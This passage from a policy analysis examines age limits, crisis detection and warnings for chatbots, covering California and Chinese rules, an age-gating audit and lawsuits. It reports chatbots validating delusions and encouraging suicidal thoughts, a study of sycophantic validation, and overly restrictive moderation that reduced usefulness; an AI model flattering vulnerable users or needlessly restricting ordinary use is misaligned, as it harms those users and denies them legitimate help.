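The signal is still self-declaration, but ideally a parent declares the child's age once, instead of the child declaring it for every app. It also reveals little, since the app receives only an age bracket and no document or face scan. There are no error rates yet, and accuracy will depend on what people enter. Transformer notes that children can get around Apple's similar system by persuading a parent to enter a false age or by using another phone. If a parent enters only an age and not a birth date, the device also has no exact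 date for moving the child into the adult bracket.

The developer must follow the signal unless it has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the user's age is different. The statute's examples come from account holders, such as a parent who entered a child's age in a family account. The statute does not settle whether a child's remark in a chat would count. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, but companies that try in good faith to comply are not liable for a wrong signal.

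The final version of the Act covers apps but not browsers or websites, so a child who uses a chatbot only through a browser sends no signal. Lawmakers considered including both, which EFF, a digital rights group, opposed as a threat to speech, privacy and security. The Act also exempts open-source operating systems. The law firm Kelley Drye points out in *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* that the Act does not specify how a developer should respond to a user's age, so any restriction has to come from another law. Utah and Texas have chosen a stricter model, in which app stores must verify ages by a commercially reasonable method.

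### The age-gating audit

Chatbot users may also reveal their age in conversation. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five popular chatbots could recognise a child this way, and whether they would then act on it. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. Their operators all barred under-13s, although Google made an exception for supervised accounts.

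The researchers wrote scripts for imaginary users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match their ages, and others for teenagers and adults. Some of the children's messages contained explicit clues, such as "i am 9 years old" or a school year, and others contained implicit ones, such as a question about adding coins or a request for programmes like a favourite cartoon. After each clue, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. They ended each conversation by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would still answer. They ran 1,050 conversations between December 2025 and January 2026, 720 of them with the child scripts.

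The table shows how often the chatbots guessed an age under 13.

| Scripted age | One explicit clue | One implicit clue | Six implicit clues in one chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |
| All | 93% | 19% | 42% |

When explicit clues followed the implicit ones in the same conversation, accuracy rose to 99%. But no chatbot blocked a user it had identified as a child. In two of the 720 conversations, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult, but neither reply mentioned parental consent.

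Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance", partly because some chatbots adopted a childish style while declining to guess that the user was a child. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that a language model normally keeps answering unless its operator has told it to stop or built another mechanism to end the chat. The researchers' follow-up supports this. They gave a Gemini model written instructions to track the user's likely age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It stopped 59 of 60 conversations that contained a single explicit clue, but only six of 72 that contained a single implicit clue, all from the scripted five-year-old. It is therefore easy to make a chatbot act on a plain statement of age, and the operators had not done so.

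The audit provides less evidence about teenagers. Even after six implicit clues, the chatbots recognised the 11-year-old in only one of 15 conversations, and the signs that distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old are even fainter. The scripts also ran without user accounts, so a system like OpenAI's would have had no account history to analyse. Real children may write differently, or may avoid mentioning their age once they learn that it ends the chat.

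### The GUARD Act and Australia's codes

The leading American proposal for a ban is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify the age of every chatbot user, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves or others, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill would allow any commercially reasonable method of age verification.

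The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. It is not known to have advanced further and is not law. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a competing effort in August, when a Senate committee advanced four other proposals on addictive design and chatbots. These conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless". Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

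Australia's binding Age-Restricted Material Codes, which industry drafted and eSafety enforces, have applied to chatbots since 9 March 2026. If a companion chatbot can generate sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material, its operator must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to it, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. The check may happen at login or when the user asks for the material. Operators can choose the method and need not ask for government ID, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026). A company that disobeys a direction to comply faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million. General-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Copilot can avoid age checks if they have safeguards against such material, according to AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids*.

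The GUARD Act would keep minors from forming a type of relationship with chatbots, whereas the Australian codes restrict minors' access to certain types of content. A chatbot that told a lonely 14-year-old it loved them but avoided sex, violence and self-harm could comply with the codes and still encourage dependence.

Australian lawmakers have since tried to address this. On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed a law that gives technology companies a digital duty of care, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The lower house had amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the amendment would require online services to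 protect children from such chatbots but does not prohibit children from using chatbots.

### The case for a ban

The argument for barring minors from chatbots, or from companion chatbots alone, has four premises:

1. Minors face a greater risk than adults.
2. Operators can identify them.
3. Excluding them lowers their risk.
4. The cost to everyone else is acceptable.

The conclusion needs all four, or at least something close to each of them.

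### Whether minors face a greater risk

Supporters of a ban often compare chatbots to places that already exclude children. eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, mentions bars and casinos, and Senator Marsha Blackburn made a similar comparison at the hearing where Megan Garcia testified. One objection is that nobody has shown that chatbots harm minors at a higher rate than they harm adults, and minors made up only 7.0% of the reports to the Human Line Project.

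We would keep children out of casinos even if they lost no more money than adults, because we let adults take risks with their own welfare that we do not let children take. The same reasoning suggests that a serious risk to minors is enough to justify a ban on their use of chatbots, even if adults face the same risk. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine make that risk hard to dismiss, although no court has established what part the chatbots played.

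Another weakness of the comparison is that a casino offers a child nothing of value. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues against cutting children off from beneficial tools. An eSafety survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. A ban on companions would therefore affect fairly few children, while a ban on all chatbots would affect most children, including many who use chatbots for schoolwork.

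But the narrower ban might miss some of the most serious cases, such as Raine's, which involved a general-purpose assistant. Inman Grant has also observed that assistants and companions are starting to have similar features.

### Whether operators can identify them

A ban can be worthwhile even though no method identifies every minor. If OpenAI's system misses 12% of minors, it still identifies 88%. Shops sometimes sell alcohol to 17-year-olds, but few people consider the age limit pointless.

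A more serious objection is that teenagers who are strongly attached to a chatbot, and who may also be most at risk, have the most reason to evade the checks by lying about their age, borrowing an adult's account or hiding their location. Behavioural prediction could partly offset this, because heavy users give the operator more evidence to analyse. But that advantage disappears if the teenager opens a new account or uses a chatbot without logging in, which all five chatbots in the audit allowed.

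The objection is stronger against some age limits than others. The audit suggests that operators could easily block a nine-year-old who gives their age. Enforcing a limit of 18, which most proposed bans use, is much harder. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, quoted in Transformer, says there is no meaningful way to tell a person aged 17 and a half from an 18-year-old. Identity documents can show the difference, but only if operators ask adults for them too.

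### Whether exclusion lowers their risk

Excluded minors may use other chatbots instead. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), by researchers at New York University's CSMaP, reports that after American states began requiring age checks on pornography sites, some users hid their location with a VPN and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Non-compliant sites also gained many British users in the month after the United Kingdom began enforcing similar rules. CSMaP warns that chatbot users could move to offshore companies, or to open-source models that run on users' own computers, where no operator can intervene.

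A ban can still reduce harm if some minors move to other chatbots. Suppose a fraction *d* of the excluded minors move to a chatbot that is *m* times as risky, and the others stop using chatbots. The group's total risk falls as long as *d* × *m* is less than 1. If a quarter of them move, the other chatbot would have to be at least four times as risky to cancel out the benefit. This simple calculation assumes that those who move were at average risk to begin with. If the most vulnerable minors are the most likely to move, a ban is less effective than the calculation suggests.

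Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in late 2025, about a year after Garcia sued it. According to eSafety, it then introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026. The restriction shows that a large companion service can withdraw its main feature from minors, but not yet that the minors are safer. eSafety reports only what the company did. Evidence on whether its teenage users gave up chatbots, moved to other apps or posed as adults would be valuable for assessing displacement.

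A teenager who left Character.AI for some of the likely alternatives could have ended up with less protection. eSafety found that Chai, Nomi and Chub AI did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in a conversation, and it did not report that failing at Character.AI. Nomi and Chub AI also had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

But regulators can put pressure on the alternatives too. After receiving eSafety's questions, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Chai began charging for chat and Nomi promised stronger age checks. Each change makes it harder to switch casually, though a determined teenager could still reach Chub AI with a VPN.

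Excluding minors can also remove a source of advice or crisis-line referrals for teenagers who have nobody else to confide in, and those attached to a character may find its sudden disappearance distressing. The benefit of referrals is uncertain, though. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Raine many, and he still died. Nobody has measured whether chatbots help distressed teenagers more often than they harm them. Without that comparison, the case for exclusion is stronger for companion apps with poor safeguards than for general assistants that respond well to distress.

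### Whether the cost to others is acceptable

To exclude minors, an operator has to decide who is an adult, so an age limit affects everyone. The burden on adults depends on the method. OpenAI doesn't require most adults to prove their age, but it analyses their behaviour and places some of them in the teen version by mistake. The GUARD Act would burden more people, because it would require age checks on all chatbots even though its ban covers only companion chatbots.

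Privacy advocates object to all of these methods. Joe Mullin of EFF told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. Stored identity documents attract thieves, and a government could demand records that link a person's identity to their conversations. Such records are especially sensitive for chatbots, because people confide things in them they would not post under their own name.

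Defenders reply that a company does not have to keep what it checks. Persona deletes selfies and documents after a week, and the California signal never involves them. A zero-knowledge proof lets a user show that they are over 18 without revealing anything else. Alexis Hancock, also of EFF, would prefer this to handing over documents, but points out that no rules stop a verifier from recording when someone's status changes and combining that with other data. Australia's codes partly address this, since eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* explains that companies must consider whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the safety objective.

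In the United States, a ban would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Supporters of chatbot age limits can argue that the Court has accepted some inconvenience to adults to protect children. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, which has circulated a model bill, adds that the Court takes a narrower view of children's speech rights than of adults'.

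But the Texas law covers material that states may already keep from minors. Most conversations with a chatbot are about something else, including politics, religion and health. A chatbot also has no fixed stock of content, as CSMaP notes, so a court could not determine whether a third of it is sexual. *Paxton* therefore supports age checks for sexual role-play much better than it supports them for every chatbot. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups have criticised the GUARD Act's language as too broad.

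Age restrictions may shut minors out of more chatbots than lawmakers intend. When California was amending its Act, the film industry asked for a provision that would let developers avoid the law by barring under-18s. The Assembly committee refused, because developers could then exclude minors to avoid the cost of compliance, taking the decision away from families. Heavy penalties could also lead developers to bar minors, even from chatbots that parents would be happy for their teenagers to use.

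If a law required age checks only for companion products, most adults could use an ordinary assistant without proving their age, and most children could keep using one for schoolwork. The law would have to define a companion by how the product behaves, because a general-purpose assistant can become a confidant even if its operator never markets it as one.

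## Restricting adults who show signs of risk

An age limit does not protect adults. Restricting adults at risk is harder than restricting minors, because no document shows whether a chatbot is likely to harm someone. An operator would have to rely on what users disclose about their health, on signs of risk in their conversations, or on their own requests for limits.

### How an operator could restrict adults

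The bluntest method is to ask new users about psychiatric diagnoses and turn some away based on their answers. This would exclude many people who are well. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), discussed below, says that about 3% of American adults, or 6 to 8 million people, live with bipolar disorder. Most of them are not manic in any given week. The question would also miss people who have no diagnosis, as Allan Brooks did not, and people who choose not to disclose one.

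Operators can also use software to look for signs of distress in conversations. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, scores each message for signs of, for example, suicidal intent or delusional thinking, and the software flags the user if a score passes a threshold. The Lines complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software works roughly this way and scores every message in real time. Delusions are harder to detect from one message than from a long conversation, since a single grandiose claim might be a joke or a line from a novel.

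After a flag, the chatbot can suggest a crisis line, and the operator can limit the length of sessions, have staff read the conversation, alert a relative or suspend the account. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, de-escalate and guide people towards real-world support, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*, a Reuters report. OpenAI also says it notifies the police if a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people. In cases of acute distress, its software and trained reviewers may alert parents or guardians who have linked their accounts to the user's, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*.

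*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an anonymous woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him create material to stalk and humiliate her. Her complaint, published by Reason (2026), alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated his account and that employees later restored it. OpenAI's general caution about first filings applies here too. If the allegation is true, the software identified a dangerous user, and the failure occurred when people reviewed its decision.

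Users can also restrict themselves. Gamblers in many countries can ask a betting company to bar them for a set period, and a chatbot operator could offer something similar. A milder option would let users limit the relationship without ending it. In *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), a commentary in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), Cui Jingzi proposes separate settings for the features that most affect emotional attachment. These options raise few moral objections, but they only help people who recognise that they have a problem, and someone in the middle of a delusion often does not.

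### Why most flags could be false

Detection could reach people who do not know they are ill. But severe crises are rare among chatbot users, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag far more people wrongly than correctly.

A detector's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom it flags. Specificity is the share of people not in crisis whom it does not flag. To work out how many flags are correct, we also need the prevalence, which is the share of all users who are in crisis:

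Share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that 0.07% of users are in a psychotic or manic crisis in a given week, in line with OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and specificity. The formula gives 0.000665 ÷ (0.000665 + 0.049965), or about 1.3%, so nearly 99 out of 100 flagged users would not be in such a crisis.

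ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. At the same prevalence, 840,000 of them would be in crisis. The detector would flag 798,000 of them and miss 42,000. The number of false positives would depend on the detector's specificity.

| Specificity | Correct flags per week | False positives per week | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 798,000 | 60 million | 1.3% |
| 99% | 798,000 | 12 million | 6.2% |
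| 99.9% | 798,000 | 1.2 million | 40% |
| 99.99% | 798,000 | 120,000 | 87% |

The table is optimistic in keeping sensitivity at 95% throughout. As with age prediction, fewer false positives usually mean more missed cases.

The 0.07% figure is itself a classifier's estimate. If it is the share of users whom OpenAI's classifier flagged, the classifier's specificity must be at least 99.93%, because there can't be more false positives than flags. That would make 95% too pessimistic. But the true prevalence could also be much lower than 0.07%. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of the users who were not in crisis, only about 0.02% of users would have been in crisis. Sensitivity can't be inferred from the estimate either, since a classifier that misses most real cases can also flag very few people.

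Repeated checks increase the chance of a false flag. At 99.9% specificity, a user who is never in crisis would have about a 5% chance of at least one false flag over a year of weekly checks, if the errors were independent. In practice, the errors would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as a novelist writing about madness or someone who often discusses religious visions.

A detector is more useful if the operator already knows something about the user's risk. Suppose that 5% of users who have disclosed a bipolar diagnosis are manic in a given week. If the detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity were applied to this group, half of the users it flagged would be manic. A diagnosis can therefore help an operator interpret a worrying conversation, even though it is a poor reason to exclude someone.

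### Matching the response to the flag

With 95% specificity, there are about 75 false positives for every correct flag. A response is then worthwhile only if it helps a person in crisis at least 75 times as much as it harms a person flagged by mistake. Suggesting a crisis line could easily pass this test, because it takes a few seconds of a user's time and may occasionally save a life.

Suspending the account would be much harder to justify. The 75 people flagged by mistake might lose a tool they use for work or study, along with their past conversations. The person in crisis might not benefit either, since they could move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards or lose their only confidant. At 99.9% specificity, there are only 1.5 false positives for every correct flag, which makes a short suspension more defensible, but suspending every flagged user would still wrongly lock out 1.2 million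 people a week.

Milder responses can also make a chatbot slightly worse for a very large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He said this had made it less useful or enjoyable to many users without mental health problems, according to TechRadar's *We're entering a new age of AI moderation*.

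An operator could have staff check each flag before taking a serious step, but only if the detector is very specific. If each review took five minutes, checking every flag would require about 127,000 full-time reviewers at 95% specificity and about 4,200 at 99.9%. A more practical system would respond mildly and automatically to most flags and send only the clearest or most dangerous cases to a person.

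### China's 2026 measures

China has adopted a graduated system of this sort in its national Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules cover services that simulate a person's personality and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve such interaction.

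For adults, the required response depends on what the operator detects:

- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the operator must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI.
- If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help.
- If a user clearly shows a life-threatening state, such as attempting self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the operator must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

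None of these steps excludes an adult, but an earlier draft went further. The December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) would have required operators to assess each user's emotions and dependence, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user explicitly raised suicide. Operators would also have had to restrict or cut off service to any user they found to present a major safety risk.

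The final rules still require operators to notice users in danger, but they don't require a human to take over. The last provision now requires operators to restrict or suspend a service that has a major safety risk, instead of cutting off the user. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, reproduces the full text.

The final rules, however, ask for more information from ordinary adults. The draft required an emergency contact only from minors and older people, but the final version directs operators to collect one from users in general. 钟 (2026) tested several services for *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article in the overseas edition of People's Daily, and found that EVE and MoMood required adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number, so even adults who show no sign of risk must now give up anonymity to use these services.

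China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), summarises the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress and limit excessive use. For adults, the specific provision on long use is a reminder after every two hours, which they can ignore. The Measures give special protection to minors and older people but have no separate category for people with a mental illness. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises this definition of vulnerable groups as too narrow and proposes adding mental condition. That would fit the evidence on harm better, but operators would have to collect or infer health information to apply it.

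The largest companies responded by removing features from everyone. Doubao and Qwen, China's two biggest consumer AI apps, closed their custom personas around 15 July after about ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Just Security reports that some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives, and others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover. Smaller apps kept running, so attached users could switch to them. The closures may have protected some people from dependence, but they also distressed adults who had shown no sign of risk.

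### Autonomy and capacity

The main moral objection to restricting adults is that they are entitled to take risks with their own welfare. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between hard and soft paternalism. Hard paternalism protects competent adults from the consequences of choices they make freely. Soft paternalism permits interference only if a choice is not really voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. In a standard example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A passer-by may hold him back if there is no time to warn him, because the man presumably does not want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him.

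Barring someone with bipolar disorder from using chatbots while they are well would be hard paternalism. They may know that the illness could return and decide that using a chatbot is worth the risk, just as they might decide to drink alcohol or work night shifts.

Defenders of restriction can reply that a person in psychosis may lack the capacity to choose. To judge capacity, doctors and courts generally ask whether someone can understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a decision. A person who believes that God is speaking through a chatbot may understand the sentence "this is software" but be unable to weigh it. Soft paternalism would then permit an operator to interfere.

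This reply is a better argument for a pause than for a ban. Capacity can return when an episode ends, so the restriction should end too. A classifier can only flag conversations that resemble those of people who lack capacity, and many of the adults it flags will be able to decide for themselves. An operator that pauses an account should therefore give the user a quick way to reach a human reviewer.

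Some people could agree to restrictions in advance. While well, a person with bipolar disorder could tell the operator which signs preceded earlier episodes, whom to contact and how long to limit the service. Psychiatric patients sometimes leave similar instructions about their treatment. Any restriction would then follow the person's own decision, and false positives would be less of a problem because the people who signed up would have a much higher risk than the average user. This arrangement would not help anyone having a first episode.

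Feinberg was writing about the limits of criminal law, and a company that closes an account is not imposing a criminal penalty. The autonomy objection has more force if the law requires the exclusion or every major operator adopts the same rule. It has much less force when a user threatens someone else. Preventing Stein-Erik Soelberg from harming his mother, for example, would not have been paternalism.

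### Surveillance and disclosure

An operator has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few users in crisis. Each flag creates a record that a particular person may be psychotic or suicidal, and that record could leak or end up in court. Operators usually store conversations already, so an automatic scan that prompts a gentler reply adds fairly little intrusion if the operator doesn't keep the result. Sending the conversation to a reviewer or a relative is much more intrusive. A user may come to fear the emergency contact they chose at registration, and a false alarm could reveal their private thoughts to that person.

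Restriction can also discourage honesty. If users learn that they may lose their account for mentioning suicidal thoughts, some will stop mentioning them. The operator would then lack the information it needs to recognise a crisis, and the user might not be referred to human help. This is another reason to respond mildly to disclosures, especially when someone describes a diagnosis or a dark thought but shows no immediate danger.

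### The lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026. He was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024 and, according to his complaint, told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication several times. He alleges that during a manic episode in early 2025, the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ, later posed as a divine being and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. He attempted suicide that March and survived. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the filing, according to Deccan Chronicle.

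In Tech Justice Law's press release *OpenAI Ignored Internal Research*, the lawyers describe the suit as the first against OpenAI to detail the risks to disabled users. The disability claim is that OpenAI offered everyone the same product although it knew the product was more dangerous for people with certain illnesses. According to the complaint, OpenAI denied Lines "full and equal" service because of his disability when it provided the product without "modification, accommodation, or warning".

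That language resembles California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which entitles disabled people to full and equal services from businesses. But none of the suit's seven counts relies on it or any other disability rights law. The counts concern defective design, missing warnings, unlicensed medical advice, unfair business practices and Altman's personal role in safety testing. Lines uses the disability argument to support these claims by suggesting that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and that its conduct was especially bad. A victory for Lines would therefore not necessarily establish that an unsafe chatbot discriminates against people with bipolar disorder.

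The complaint cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users are in crisis in a given week as evidence that the company knew about the danger. It wrongly converts this figure into 800,000 users instead of 560,000. The estimate counts people in crisis whatever the cause, so it cannot show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was making them ill.

Lines wants OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of self-harm or suicide, refuse requests for such methods, warn about psychological dependence and submit to independent audits. His lawyers say basic protections would have helped all consumers. But the complaint also argues that ChatGPT should have flagged a user with a known bipolar diagnosis who made grandiose claims for weeks. Lines therefore wants ChatGPT to detect users at risk and intervene in their conversations, but he doesn't ask the court to keep people with bipolar disorder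 from using it.

Excluding people by diagnosis would create a more direct discrimination problem, because the operator would be deliberately denying them a service. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act allow businesses to impose legitimate safety requirements, but these must be based on actual risks, not stereotypes about disabled people. Courts disagree about whether the Act covers businesses that operate only online. If it does, a rule barring everyone with bipolar disorder would be hard to defend, since it would exclude millions of people who are well. A temporary limit based on what a user is doing now would be easier to defend.

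### People at risk who benefit

Restriction can also take away something that helps. In the Danish psychiatric records described earlier, notes of possible benefit were almost as common as notes of possible harm. The records can't show which outcome is more common among patients in general, but they suggest that banning psychiatric patients from using chatbots would deprive some of them of a benefit.

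Just Security cites a June 2026 study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of these users found the advice helpful. This is weak evidence of benefit, because people tend to rate validating conversations highly even when they are misleading. Just Security also cites research in which brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults.

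Chatbot companionship looks less helpful over the longer term. A gerontologist's letter in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) cites a study in which people with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but this use did not offset the negative outcomes. A chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening and still make someone less likely to call a friend. If so, excluding isolated users would take away the short-term relief without giving them anyone else to talk to. Limiting long sessions might preserve more of the benefit.

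### Older adults with dementia

Dementia also raises the question of capacity, but the impairment is more lasting. The same letter argues that informed consent becomes meaningless when someone can't understand that they are talking to a machine. It also cites a study in which 69% of older adults were uncomfortable with the idea of being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human.

But artificial companions can help people with dementia. Studies of PARO, a robotic seal designed for hospitals and nursing homes, found that it eased symptoms of anxiety and depression and often reduced the need for medication. PARO responds to touch and sound but does not hold a conversation, so it cannot promise to meet someone or give them an address. Its benefits are a reason not to bar people with dementia from all artificial companions, but they don't show that a chatbot would be as safe.

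China's draft rules would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives. The final version drops this ban and requires guidance and prominent risk warnings for older users, but these may do little for someone who forgets or cannot understand them. A relative or carer is better placed to choose suitable limits for a person with advanced dementia, although many people in the early stages can still decide for themselves.

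Thongbue Wongbandue's case shows why distress detection is not enough for this group. The apparent danger was a romantic invitation that he believed, and a classifier for despair could easily have missed it. His family knew about his cognitive impairment, so a limit they could set might have protected him better than one that depended on his messages.

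## Warnings and reminders

Operators can show a warning to everyone without having to identify which users are minors, are ill or have dementia. But a warning prevents harm only if it changes what the user believes or does.

### Four kinds of warning

Lawmakers and companies use four kinds of message as warnings, and each depends on a different reaction.

| Warning | What the user learns | What has to change |
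|---|---|---|
| AI notice | The chatbot is a machine | The user must have thought otherwise, and must trust it or confide in it less after learning the truth |
| Risk statement | The chatbot may, for example, agree with users who are wrong | The user must apply this to their own conversation and discount the replies |
| Break reminder | The session has gone on for a long time | The user must stop, for long enough to sleep, think or see other people |
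| Crisis referral | Human help is available | The user must contact the service, and the service must help |

Notices that a chatbot is an AI and statements about its risks work by changing what users believe. But a user can accept a risk statement and still find the chatbot's next reply convincing. Break reminders and crisis referrals can work without giving users new information, as long as users act on them.

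### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, contains all four kinds of warning. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

- **AI notice:** Operators must state that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always say so.
- **Risk statement:** Operators must tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".
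- **Break reminder:** At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, operators must remind known minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- **Crisis referral:** Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. It must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

The self-harm protocol goes beyond a warning because it also governs what the chatbot may produce. The other duties are modest. The risk statement does not mention flattery, delusions or dependence. The general AI notice depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled, so it may not protect someone whose cognitive impairment makes them easier to mislead. Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, but the three-hour reminder would not have covered him because he was an adult.

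According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier, broader version would have required AI reminders every three hours for all users. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique associated with gambling machines.

California replaced the part about minors within a year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the replacement, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The text published by CalMatters keeps reminders for children but adds default time limits and rules on how the chatbot behaves. The old break reminder appears to lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before the new one becomes compulsory.

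### Telling users that the chatbot is not human

Users learn little from a notice that a chatbot is an AI if they already know it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such notices with 1,500 British adults, just before a European Union rule requiring them took effect. Each participant rated their support for a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent one. In every group, 98–99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI.

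*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on more personal subjects. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own life. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified. A banner stating "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on participants' trust in the chatbot, their belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

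Both studies recruited participants through an online research platform, which probably attracts few people with advanced dementia. An AI notice could still matter to someone like Thongbue Wongbandue.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), that the notice might harm lonely users. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companion is a machine but become attached anyway. Some confide in it because a machine will not judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder that the chatbot is not human could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper's argument.

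A reminder could also be painful. Someone whose only source of comfort is a chatbot may feel more alone when told that it is not a person. In extreme cases, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, reminders could contribute to suicidal thinking in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its reality. Campos-Castillo points out that a young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message.

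That message doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death, and the wider argument is a hypothesis about isolated users that neither trial tested. In the British trial, the notice did not make participants feel meaningfully warmer or colder towards the chatbot, but they had talked with it about policy for only a few minutes. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders, but they want researchers to find out when to send them and when to withhold them, since a notice during a homework session is probably less risky than one during a conversation about loneliness.

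### Warning users about sycophancy

A risk statement can at least tell users something they don't know. Ibrahim and colleagues tested two. One warned that the chatbot might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong, and the other added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Both labels slightly reduced participants' trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and how likely they were to use it again. But participants felt just as understood and cared for, and neither label reliably changed how sure they were that they were in the right in the conflict or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

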